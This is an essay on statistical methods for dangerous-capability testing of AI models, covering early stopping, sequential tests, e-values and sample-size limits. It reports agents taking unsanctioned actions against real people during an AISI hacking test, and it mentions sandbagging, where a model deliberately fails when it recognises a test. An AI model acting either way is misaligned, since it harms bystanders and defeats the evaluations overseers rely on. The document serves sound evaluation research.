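Medical researchers have argued about the same bias for years, because they sometimes stop a trial early when a treatment appears to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for this reason with 424 that had not, all addressing the same 63 questions. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early as in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the trials that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43%.

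The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, the gap remained even in trials with a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

Several statisticians rejected the comparison. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that trials stop early because their results are good, so those trials should be expected to show better results than the rest. In a separate letter, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that bias should be averaged over all the trials that use a procedure, not just those that stopped early. Measured that way, they wrote, the bias is negligible, and leaving the early-stopping trials out of a pooled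 analysis would itself create a bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials that stop early tend to overstate the effect, but said that statisticians can correct the estimate, and that it may be unethical to keep patients on a worse treatment to get a more precise one.

Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the exaggeration remained, with a ratio of 0.85, when they compared the early-stopping trials with all trials, including those stopped early. They added that few published trials apply the available corrections.

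The defenders have a good case for large trials, which usually require very strong evidence before they stop, often from hundreds of events. Their case does not extend to a capability test that ends at the first success. The 15.8% figure is an average over every test that uses this procedure, so the procedure is badly biased by the defenders' own definition. It also stops after one event, and Bassler and colleagues found large exaggeration below 500 events.

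Goodman and colleagues' advice about pooling does apply here. If 100 teams test models with a 5% success rate and each stops at its first success, they will record 100 successes in about 2,000 runs, which gives the right rate. Averaging the teams' separate estimates would give about 16%. A reviewer who combines tests should therefore divide total successes by total runs, including the tests that stopped early.

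### Choosing whether to continue

Once a success has passed the checks, further runs cannot strengthen the possibility claim and only add to the cost.

The risk of harm is a stronger reason to stop. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test, as a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes some of them taking sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm. But at that frequency, evaluators who made 50 more runs after a verified success to estimate the success rate could expect about eight more instances.

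A hazard may call for pausing tests instead of ending them. After the incident, AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. If testing never resumes, a success that evaluators verified before the pause still counts as a positive result, but the success rate remains unknown.

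Evaluators should continue testing when a decision depends on how often the model succeeds, how reliable it is or what a success costs. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78%. Stopping after the first success would have left that bound at 5%. At the median price, the 11 extra runs cost about $1,850.

Continuing after a first success also lets evaluators compare models that can all do a task. On the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware, Irregular measured a success rate of 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra. On the Easy challenges, the rates were 14% and 63%. Stopping at the first success on each challenge could have hidden much of that difference.

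For the network example, a workable rule is to pause at the first recorded success, check it, and, if it is real, tell the developer at once so that work on safeguards can begin. If the runs are safe, the evaluators continue until the fifth verified success or 100 runs, whichever comes first. A model at the danger threshold has a 56% chance of reaching five successes within 100 runs, and a model at the acceptable rate has about a 0.02% chance. If the fifth success ends the test, the estimated success rate is 4/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs completed. If the test reaches its limit with fewer than five successes, the estimate is the number of successes divided by 100. Used together, these formulas give an unbiased estimate.

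## Looking at results during the test

A rule such as "stop at the fifth success or after 100 runs" lets the results affect the length of a test, but only in a way that the evaluators chose beforehand. In practice, people often look at the results partway through and then decide whether to continue. This is called optional stopping, and it can make a conclusion much less reliable than it looks. Someone who wants a particular answer can keep testing until the results support it and then stop.

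Checking results during a test and stopping when they look favourable can produce many false findings. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that play poker, shifted the results of 71,439 hands so that the true effect was exactly zero. It then simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries from those hands and let each one stop as soon as an ordinary confidence interval looked favourable. Of these entries, 61% falsely showed an effect, half of them within 59 hands. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary interval keeps its stated accuracy only if the evaluator set the number of observations in advance.

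### Which mistake a developer gains from

The developer of an AI model usually gains from a negative finding, because evidence of danger can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The main error to guard against in a dangerous capability test is therefore concluding that a capability is absent when the model has it. A developer can make this error more likely by stopping early when nothing has been found, or by extending the test after the model succeeds until the results look safe. The classic warning about drug trials concerns the opposite error, because a sponsor gains from a positive finding and researchers may keep collecting data until the drug appears to work.

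Suppose a developer plans 59 runs. A model with a success rate at the danger threshold of 5% has a 4.8% chance of failing all 59, but a 36% chance of failing the first 20. If the developer stops after 20 failures and calls the result negative, the chance of false absence is about seven times what the plan allowed. Twenty failures are still evidence, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 14%, well above the 5% threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

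Testing software can automate the same mistake. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, lists skipping a task's remaining repeats after repeated wrong answers as a common way to save computation. This makes sense on many ordinary benchmarks, but in a dangerous capability test, a rule that drops a task after five straight failures would drop 77% of the tasks on which the model has a 5% success rate.

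### Extending a test until the numbers look safe

If all 59 runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just below 5%, and the evaluators can report that the model is probably below the danger threshold. Suppose instead that one run succeeds and the developer asks for more runs. One success in 93 runs also gives an upper bound just below 5%, and so do two successes in 124 runs. Each bound is valid if the evaluators chose that number of runs at the start, but a developer who can extend the test from 59 runs to 93 and then to 124 gets three chances to pass.

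For a model whose true rate is 5%, the chances are:

Pass at run 59, with no successes: 0.95^59 = 4.85%

Pass at run 93, with one success in the first 59 runs and none in the next 34: 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 = 2.63%

Pass at run 124, with two successes by run 93 and none afterwards: (4,278 − 561) × 0.05² × 0.95^122 = 1.78%

In the last line, 4,278 is the number of ways to place two successes among 93 runs. The 561 ways that put both after run 59 don't count, because the model would already have passed at run 59. The three chances add up to 9.26%, almost twice the 5% that the report would imply.

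Allowing a third success by run 153 raises the total to 10.6%, and a fourth by run 181 raises it to 11.7%. With no limit on the extensions, a model exactly at the threshold would be certain to pass eventually. The developer could also blame every success on a technical fault and restart the count. A model with a 5% success rate takes about 390 runs on average to produce 59 failures in a row, so this trick is practical if runs are cheap.

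Stopping at the first success does not carry this risk. If a verdict of absence requires 59 failures, one real success rules it out whether or not the evaluators make the remaining runs, so the chance of a false verdict of absence stays at 4.85%.

That rule causes false alarms. A model with an acceptable success rate of 0.5% has a 26% chance of at least one success in 59 runs (1 − 0.995^59). If evaluators treat any success as proof that the rate is dangerous, they will wrongly flag about a quarter of such models. A success still proves the possibility claim, and the correction for estimates that follow a first success still applies. But the rate claim needs a test that a model can pass despite a success.

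### Fixed tests and planned looks

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, notes that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule. The simplest way to avoid the problem is not to stop early when testing a claim about the success rate. Before the test, the evaluators choose the number of runs and the number of successes they will tolerate, and they then finish every run regardless of the results.

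| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of passing a model with a 5% rate | Chance of flagging a model with a 0.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 26% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 8% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 2.5% |

These are the numbers the developer misused above. They are valid here because the evaluators pick one row before the test and cannot switch to another.

Evaluators who want a chance to finish early can plan several looks and divide the permitted error among them. With three looks and a total of 5%, each look gets 1.67%. The model then passes if it has no successes in the first 80 runs, one in the first 119 or two in the first 153. The total chance of false absence cannot exceed 5%, the sum of the three shares. It is 3.3%, because the sum counts sequences of results that would pass at more than one look more than once.

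The statistician Stuart Pocock published a less wasteful method for clinical trials in 1977. It applies one strict standard at every look, chosen so that the total error comes to 5%. In the network example, a standard of 2.5% per look gives a 4.8% total chance of false absence. The model passes with no successes in 72 runs, one success in 110 or two in 142. An acceptable model would pass at run 72 about 70% of the time, and the evaluators would wrongly flag it about 3% of the time.

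*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to AI benchmarks. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping once each score was accurate to within 2.5 points could save 80% of the cost. This version of the method assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for average scores over many questions. In 72 runs, a model at the danger threshold would produce only three or four successes on average, too few for that assumption, so the figures above use exact binomial probabilities. Both versions require the evaluators to fix the number of looks in advance, because an unplanned fourth look would bring back the original problem.

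### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s, for quality control in factories, that allows a look after every single observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, here a 5% success rate and a 0.5% success rate, by updating their likelihood ratio after each run. For this purpose it helps to turn the ratio upside down, so that large values favour the acceptable rate:

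ratio = P(results so far, at 0.5%) ÷ P(results so far, at 5%)

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.995/0.95, or 1.047, and each success multiplies it by 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluators stop and accept the lower rate. If the ratio falls to 1/20, they stop and call the rate dangerous. Otherwise they make another run.

If every run fails, the number of runs needed is:

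ln(20) ÷ ln(0.995/0.95) = 2.996 ÷ 0.0463 = 64.7

So the model passes the test after 65 straight failures. Each success divides the ratio by ten, and it takes ln(10)/0.0463, or about 50, more failures to offset that. With one success the model passes at run 116, and with two it passes at run 167. The developer in the earlier example required only 93 and 124 runs in these cases. The model fails the test if a second success comes by run 36 or a third by run 87.

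A short argument shows why frequent looks do no harm. Take any sequence of results that ends with the ratio at 20 or more. By definition, this sequence is at least 20 times as probable at a 0.5% rate as at a 5% rate. Adding up all such sequences gives:

P(ratio reaches 20, at 5%) ≤ P(ratio reaches 20, at 0.5%) ÷ 20 ≤ 1/20

The chance of false absence is therefore at most 5%, however many times the evaluators look. By the same reasoning, the chance of flagging an acceptable model is also at most 5%.

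An acceptable model passes at run 65 in 72% of tests and needs a little over 80 runs on average, compared with 124 in the fixed test that keeps both error rates at or below 5%. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a saving of up to 40%. A test can still take many runs, so evaluators should set a maximum and report the rate claim as inconclusive if the ratio has crossed neither boundary by then. The test also provides little information about rates between the two hypotheses. For a model with a rate near 2%, the effects of successes and failures on the ratio roughly cancel out, and the model is about as likely to pass as to fail.

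### Betting against danger

Statisticians have recently generalised Wald's idea with e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

In the network example, an evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is 5%. Each failed run multiplies the money by 1.047, and each success cuts it to a tenth. If the rate really is 5%, the average multiplier per run is:

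0.95 × (0.995/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.005/0.05) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

The game is fair, so the evaluator gains nothing on average. If the rate is above 5%, the evaluator loses money on average.

By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with $1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. No bet is favourable, so if many bettors each start with $1 and plan to quit at $20, their average final sum cannot be more than $1. If more than 1 in 20 of them reached $20, those winners alone would push the average above $1.

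A developer can't exploit this rule by asking for more runs after a success, because the success has already cost the evaluator nine tenths of the money and only a long series of failures will win it back. The plain 59-run test is a riskier version of the same bet. Each failure multiplies the money by 1/0.95, so it reaches $20 after 59 failures, but a single success loses everything. Wald's version takes six more failures to reach $20, but the evaluator can still get there after a success.

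E-values are also more flexible than Wald's original test. Evaluators may change the size of the bet before each run. The runs need not be independent, as long as a dangerous model would have at least a 5% chance of success on each one, whatever happened on earlier runs. To get a range of plausible success rates, evaluators can bet against every possible rate at once and keep those against which they have not yet won $20. This range is called a confidence sequence, and Hsu and Shekhar show how to build one for language models. It remains valid however often evaluators check the results, so it has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

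### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Two teams could each record one success in 93 runs, on the same run, after starting with different plans. One team planned 93 runs from the start, while the other planned 59 and extended the test after the success. A frequentist, who judges a method by how often it would go wrong if people used it repeatedly, accepts the first team's upper bound and rejects the second team's. Many Bayesians find this absurd, because the two teams saw the same results.

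On the Bayesian view, the stopping rule describes what the evaluators intended and is not evidence about the model. At a success rate of p, the probability of that sequence is p × (1 − p)^92 for both teams. The sequence is therefore about seven times as probable at 0.5% as at 5%, and both teams should change their odds of danger by that factor.

*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records a 1959 meeting where statisticians argued about this. Leonard Savage, defending the Bayesian side, gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter draws balls, putting each one back, until the evidence favors the mostly red urn by more than 10 to 1, which takes three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the experimenter has a 26 in 27 chance of never reaching that lead. In general, Savage said, the chance of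 producing misleading odds of 10 to 1 is at most a tenth, however long the experimenter continues.

Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios ignore the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If someone deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." George Barnard, who had first persuaded Savage that stopping rules were irrelevant, now thought they were irrelevant only when the alternatives were precisely specified. He argued that researchers testing a single hypothesis with no definite alternative do need to know how the experiment ended.

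In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2013) gives the modern frequentist answer that a stopping rule is more than a private intention, because it changes which results the experiment can produce. A plan to continue until the result looks good removes some or all of the outcomes that would have looked bad. A reader who ignores the plan cannot tell how severely the experiment tested the claim.

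In the network example, whether the extension misleads a Bayesian depends on the prior, which is the probability assigned to each success rate before the test. The table compares a prior that allows only rates of 5% and 0.5%, with equal probability, to a flat prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Result | Evidence for 0.5% over 5% | Probability of danger, two-rate prior | Probability of a rate of 5% or more, flat prior |
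|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 59 runs | 15 to 1 | 6% | 4.6% |
| 1 success in 93 runs | 7 to 1 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 2 successes in 124 runs | 2.8 to 1 | 26% | 4.8% |

The extended tests give weaker reassurance under the two-rate prior, whether or not anyone knows why they were long, but all three results look equally safe under the flat prior. If the developer extends tests as described above, a Bayesian who uses the flat prior and passes any model with less than a 5% probability of danger will pass a model with a true rate of 5% in 9.3% of tests, the same error rate that troubled the frequentist.

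This fits the simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017). If the true values vary according to the prior, Bayesian odds match how often each hypothesis is true, whatever the stopping rule. This may not hold when researchers choose a default prior for convenience and the true value is fixed. *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1984) had made the similar point that a wrong prior distorts results more when the decision to stop depends on the data. The flat prior fits a hard cyber range poorly, since it implies that half of all models would take over the network more than half the time.

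Evaluators can run a sound test without settling this dispute. Savage's limit on misleading odds is the same as the limit Ville's inequality sets on a bettor's winnings. Suppose a test stops when the results are 20 times as likely under one of two success rates, both named in advance, as under the other. This rule gives frequentists a known limit on the error rate and Bayesians a usable measure of evidence. Publishing the stopping rule and the order of successes and failures lets readers from either school do their own calculations.

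### AISI's optstop and rare successes

In 2026, AISI released optstop, free software that decides during an evaluation when to stop collecting data. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes its design and justifies it partly by the Bayesian argument that stopping rules don't affect the evidence. The software calculates a 97% credible interval, which is the range that contains the success rate with 97% probability, given the prior and the data. It then applies two rules:

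- Precision: stop when the interval is narrow enough. The target width in the main tests was 5 percentage points.
- Stabilisation: stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow, so that further runs would add little.

Both rules apply to repeats of a single task and to whole groups of tasks. As a safeguard for rare successes, when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be narrower than 1 point. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that stopping is most dangerous in such cases, because one rare success may be what the test exists to find.

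Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. The tasks came from public benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA Diamond and WritingBench. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repeats. Pilditch ran all the planned trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.6 percentage points.

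Those savings are weak evidence that a shortened test would catch rare dangerous successes. One success in 2,000 trials changes the average score by only 0.05 points, so a shortened test can reproduce the average almost exactly and still miss the success. If a lone success is equally likely to come at any point, a test that skips 57% of the trials has a 57% chance of missing it, and one that skips 97% has a 97% chance. The target width is also too wide for the network example, where the dangerous and acceptable rates are only 4.5 points apart.

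The safeguard was never triggered in these tests, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data. In one case with a true success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But for this experiment Pilditch had set the safeguard to trigger at estimates below 10% instead of the usual 1%. At the usual setting, an early estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger it.

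The default prior puts about 95% of its weight on success rates between 5% and 95%, so it pulls low estimates upwards when there is little data. Overestimating is the cautious error in a safety test, but it can make a 0.5% rate look much higher. The software also sets a minimum success rate of 0.25% for every task, although an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once when the rate is 0.07%. In simulations with moderate variation between tasks, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

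Optstop is therefore better suited to measuring an ability that a model clearly has than to showing that a dangerous one is absent. AISI suggests that new users first run it on finished evaluations, or alongside a full one, to see what it would have skipped. For a dangerous capability test, it is most useful to check whether Optstop would have skipped any verified successes.

### When the test changes along the way

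The rules described so far suit evaluators who repeat one test with a settled method, but red-teamers choose each new attempt based on the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) shows what red-teamers can conclude when the results affect both what they try next and when they stop. The paper is about finding ordinary weaknesses, such as a subject in which a model gives too many wrong answers. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities if evaluators substitute a dangerous success for a weakness.

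In this method, the auditor bets against two opposing claims. One is that the system has no weakness, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below a set standard. The other is that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a budget of m observations. If the bets against the first claim multiply the stake by 20, the auditor reports a weakness. If the bets against the second do so, the system passes the audit.

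The auditor can report a weakness at any time, but starts betting on a pass only when the budget is used up. Zhou and colleagues prove that this delay is unavoidable. Any test that limits the chance of a false pass to 5% also has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a system before observation m. This is because two audits can have identical results up to that point, even if the auditor is about to find a weakness in one and there is nothing to find in the other. No rule can separate the two cases at that stage, so any rule that often passed the sound system early would pass the flawed one just as often.

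In the network example, a real success counts whenever it comes, but failures during the search for a better method do not count towards a negative result. If evaluators spend 40 runs trying new prompts and tools, and then need 65 straight failures with the final method, a negative result takes at least 105 runs.

Some of the audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations, but the weaknesses they found were large. In one simulation, a model answered as few as 25% to 40% of chemistry questions correctly against a standard of 85%, and the fastest auditor already knew where the weakness was. Twenty failed takeover attempts would be much weaker evidence.

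The experiments also showed that auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the simulated weaknesses, so the flawed systems passed. Each pass was formally correct, because it meant only that this auditor's strategy had not found a weakness. A pass supports a conclusion about the system itself only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can check part of that condition by testing a positive control with the same team and budget.

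## What can be concluded when the budget is spent without a success

If a model fails all 59 runs of the network test, evaluators can put an upper bound of just under 5% on its success rate in runs of that kind. A model with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

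For 59 runs this gives 4.95%. A model with any higher rate would fail all 59 runs less than 5% of the time.

Logarithms give a shortcut. ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so −np ≈ −3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it when a feared side effect does not occur in a trial. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised it in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, evaluators replace 0.05 with 0.01.

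| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed (95% confidence) | Failures needed (99% confidence) | Cost of the 95% test at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $503,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | $5.0 million |

The costs use GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy. Evaluators also need many more runs than the attacker has attempts. An attacker with n attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per attempt is about 0.69/n. Ruling out that rate takes 3 ÷ (0.69/n), or about 4.3n, runs without a success. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is about 4,300 runs.

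Small tests rule out very little. Several of AISI's published results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from ten attempts per model. If all ten attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%, more than five times the danger threshold in the network example. That bound is not a good estimate of the rate, because even a harmless model gets a high bound from a short test. The rule of three can likewise make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

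*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm in any trial where nothing went wrong, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. In a capability test, thoroughness is usually the harder problem.

### How far an empty test shifts the odds

The upper bound takes no account of how often an acceptable model would fail the same runs. Kaur therefore works with the likelihood ratio:

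ratio for n failures = [(1 − dangerous rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

In the network example, a model at the danger threshold has a 4.8% chance of failing all 59 runs and an acceptable model has a 74% chance, a ratio of 0.065. The test is informative because the two models' success rates per run, 5% and 0.5%, are far apart. If the acceptable rate were 2.5%, it would take 178 failures instead of 100 to bring the ratio down to 0.01.

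Kaur mostly studies benchmarks of harmful outputs, and compares a dangerous rate with an acceptable rate half as high. If those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no harmful outputs at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. An evaluator who began with a 50% probability of danger would lower it only to 44%.

The same formula shows what a given budget can never establish. For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio is roughly −np(1 − r), where p is the dangerous rate and r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous one. If N is the largest number of independent runs the evaluators can make, the lowest dangerous rate they can test to a chosen standard is:

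p_min ≈ −ln(target ratio) ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

In Kaur's example, the budget is 100,000 prompts, r is one half and the target ratio is only 0.5, which puts the limit at about 0.0014%. If a harm is rarer than that, seeing no instance of it in all 100,000 prompts would cut the odds of danger by less than half. Kaur does not say which harms fall below the limit, because nobody has measured their rates well, but argues that for those harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

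In a test of network takeovers, the budget runs out much sooner. With 100 runs, r at 0.1 and a target of 0.01, p_min is 5.1%, so the test's danger threshold is almost exactly the lowest its budget allows. Lowering that threshold to 1% and the acceptable rate to 0.1% would require 509 runs, or $509,000 if each run costs $1,000.

According to Kaur, evaluators can avoid the limit by counting a more common event. A judge that also flags borderline answers will record a higher rate for every model, and a smaller test can then separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. In the network example, evaluators could count every run that reaches step 20. But the test would then measure how often models reach step 20, and evaluators would have to show that this predicts taking over the whole network. Kaur leaves open whether skilled testers who adapt to the model's replies could find rare harms faster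 than the formula allows.

### When an empty test outweighs one success

Kaur also works out when a clean test is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For a test of n prompts, the two are equally strong at a dangerous rate of about:

ln(1/r) ÷ [2n × (1 − r)]

Above this rate the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below it the single harmful output is. For 520 prompts and r at one half, the crossing comes at 0.13%. Converting Kaur's results from bits into odds gives:

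| Dangerous rate | No harmful outputs in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 7 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the dangerous rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 to 1 for the dangerous rate |

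Kaur presents the 1% case as one where a clean result provides stronger evidence than an observed harm, with 1.4 times as many bits. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is less surprising than it sounds. At a 1% rate, a dangerous model should have produced about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one also favors the acceptable rate. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean result still stronger, only when the dangerous rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

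In the network example, this happens in tests of 26 to 50 runs. With 26 runs, finding no successes favours the acceptable rate by 3.3 to 1, and a single success favours the dangerous rate by 3.1 to 1. All of this applies only to the rate claim and leaves the possibility claim unaddressed.

### Published tests that were too small

Kaur audited the sizes of eight test suites. One measure was power, here the chance that a suite detects the difference between a model that produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. The table gives the chance that each of four of these suites would show no harmful outputs from a model whose true rate is 1% or 0.1%.

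| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of missing a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 15% | 8% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 23% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59% | under 0.1% | 12% |

Comparing two models takes far more prompts than bounding the success rate of one. A comparison with 80% power would require about 3,700 prompts per model, and none of the eight suites came close to that size. Seven were large enough to keep the chance of missing a 1% success rate below 5%, but none was large enough to do so for a 0.1% rate.

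The audit covers only the size of the test suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites do not measure harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A large suite can also be unlike real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the gap may be smaller for real attackers. An upper bound applies only to prompts or runs like those in the test, so 59 failures on one range do not bound the success rate against a different network.

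Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make a similar criticism of dangerous capability tests. They start from the assumption that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, p0, and ask whether the results are strong enough to reject it. When they applied this standard to published data, several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. At a threshold of 5%, a test with fewer than 59 runs cannot meet the standard, because even if the model failed every run, there would be too few failures to reject a 5% success rate.

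Evaluators can correct for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose they test ten and want at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement from 59 failures per capability to 104. If the evaluators claim only that the model has none of the ten, they don't need the correction. Having even one would make that claim false, and its test would produce no successes at most 5% of the time.

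Uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, usually start from the assumption that the model makes no difference. A strict statistical correction therefore makes a real danger harder to detect, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns against it. The paper also rejects "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. If 3 of 20 people succeed with the model and none of 20 succeed without it, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23), yet the true gain could be more than 30 percentage points. Researchers should instead name the largest gain they would consider harmless, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting a larger one, and claim safety only if the data show that the gain is below that limit.

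### Replacing sample size with discrimination

A large number of runs is only one way to make a failure informative. Kaur's more general formula uses the chance that a whole procedure succeeds on a dangerous model, q1, and the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one, q0:

ratio for n failed repetitions = [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n

A repetition here can be a prompt, a run or an entire campaign. In Kaur's illustration, one failed campaign with a q1 of 90% and a q0 of 10% provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Five failed campaigns with a q1 of 90% and a q0 of 85% together provide slightly less evidence than that one campaign.

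Developers often report an attack success rate, which resembles q1. Without q0, a reader cannot tell whether the procedure picks out dangerous models or succeeds on almost every model. If evaluators cannot measure q0, they can use an upper bound instead. With a q1 of 90% and a q0 of at most 30%, the ratio for one failure is at most 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another, which can matter more than the number of trials.

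### When one cause makes every run fail

The calculation with 59 runs assumes that a dangerous model has a 5% chance on each of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the elicitation method cannot draw out the capability at all, even from a model that has it. A dangerous model then fails every run for certain if the method is useless, and with probability 0.95^59 if it works:

P(59 failures, if dangerous) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.95^59 = 0.24

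A model with no capability always fails, so the likelihood ratio is 0.24 instead of 0.05. Starting from even odds, the probability of danger falls to 19% instead of 5%. More runs barely help, because no number of failures can bring the ratio below 0.2.

| Chance that the method cannot work | Ratio after 59 failures | Ratio after 100 failures | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0 |
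| 1% | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.205 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.503 | 0.5 |

Evaluators whose cost-based standard requires a ratio of 0.01 would have to be more than 99% sure that their method works on the model they are testing.

If the comparison is instead with an acceptable model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the same fault has a 20% chance of stopping that model too, the ratio falls to 0.29 after about 77 failures and then rises, reaching 0.75 after 500. A series of 500 failures would be surprising even for an acceptable model whose runs were working properly, so it is mostly evidence that something is wrong with the test.

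Sandbagging is one possible shared cause of repeated failures. A model that deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test may fail the hundredth run for the same reason as the first. A weak scaffold, the software around the model, can have the same effect even if the model is not sandbagging. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a model's score on a puzzle benchmark rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different scaffold. More runs with the weaker scaffold would have made the 62.7% estimate more precise without showing that the model could score higher.

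A missing tool can also block every run. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests, as Thesis9 notes, so no model could download hacking software. Constantin reports that the two Astra models built or repaired the tools they lacked. A model that could use a standard tool but not write one would have failed every time. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.6 Sol failed for this reason, but further runs under the same conditions could not rule it out.

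### What positive controls add

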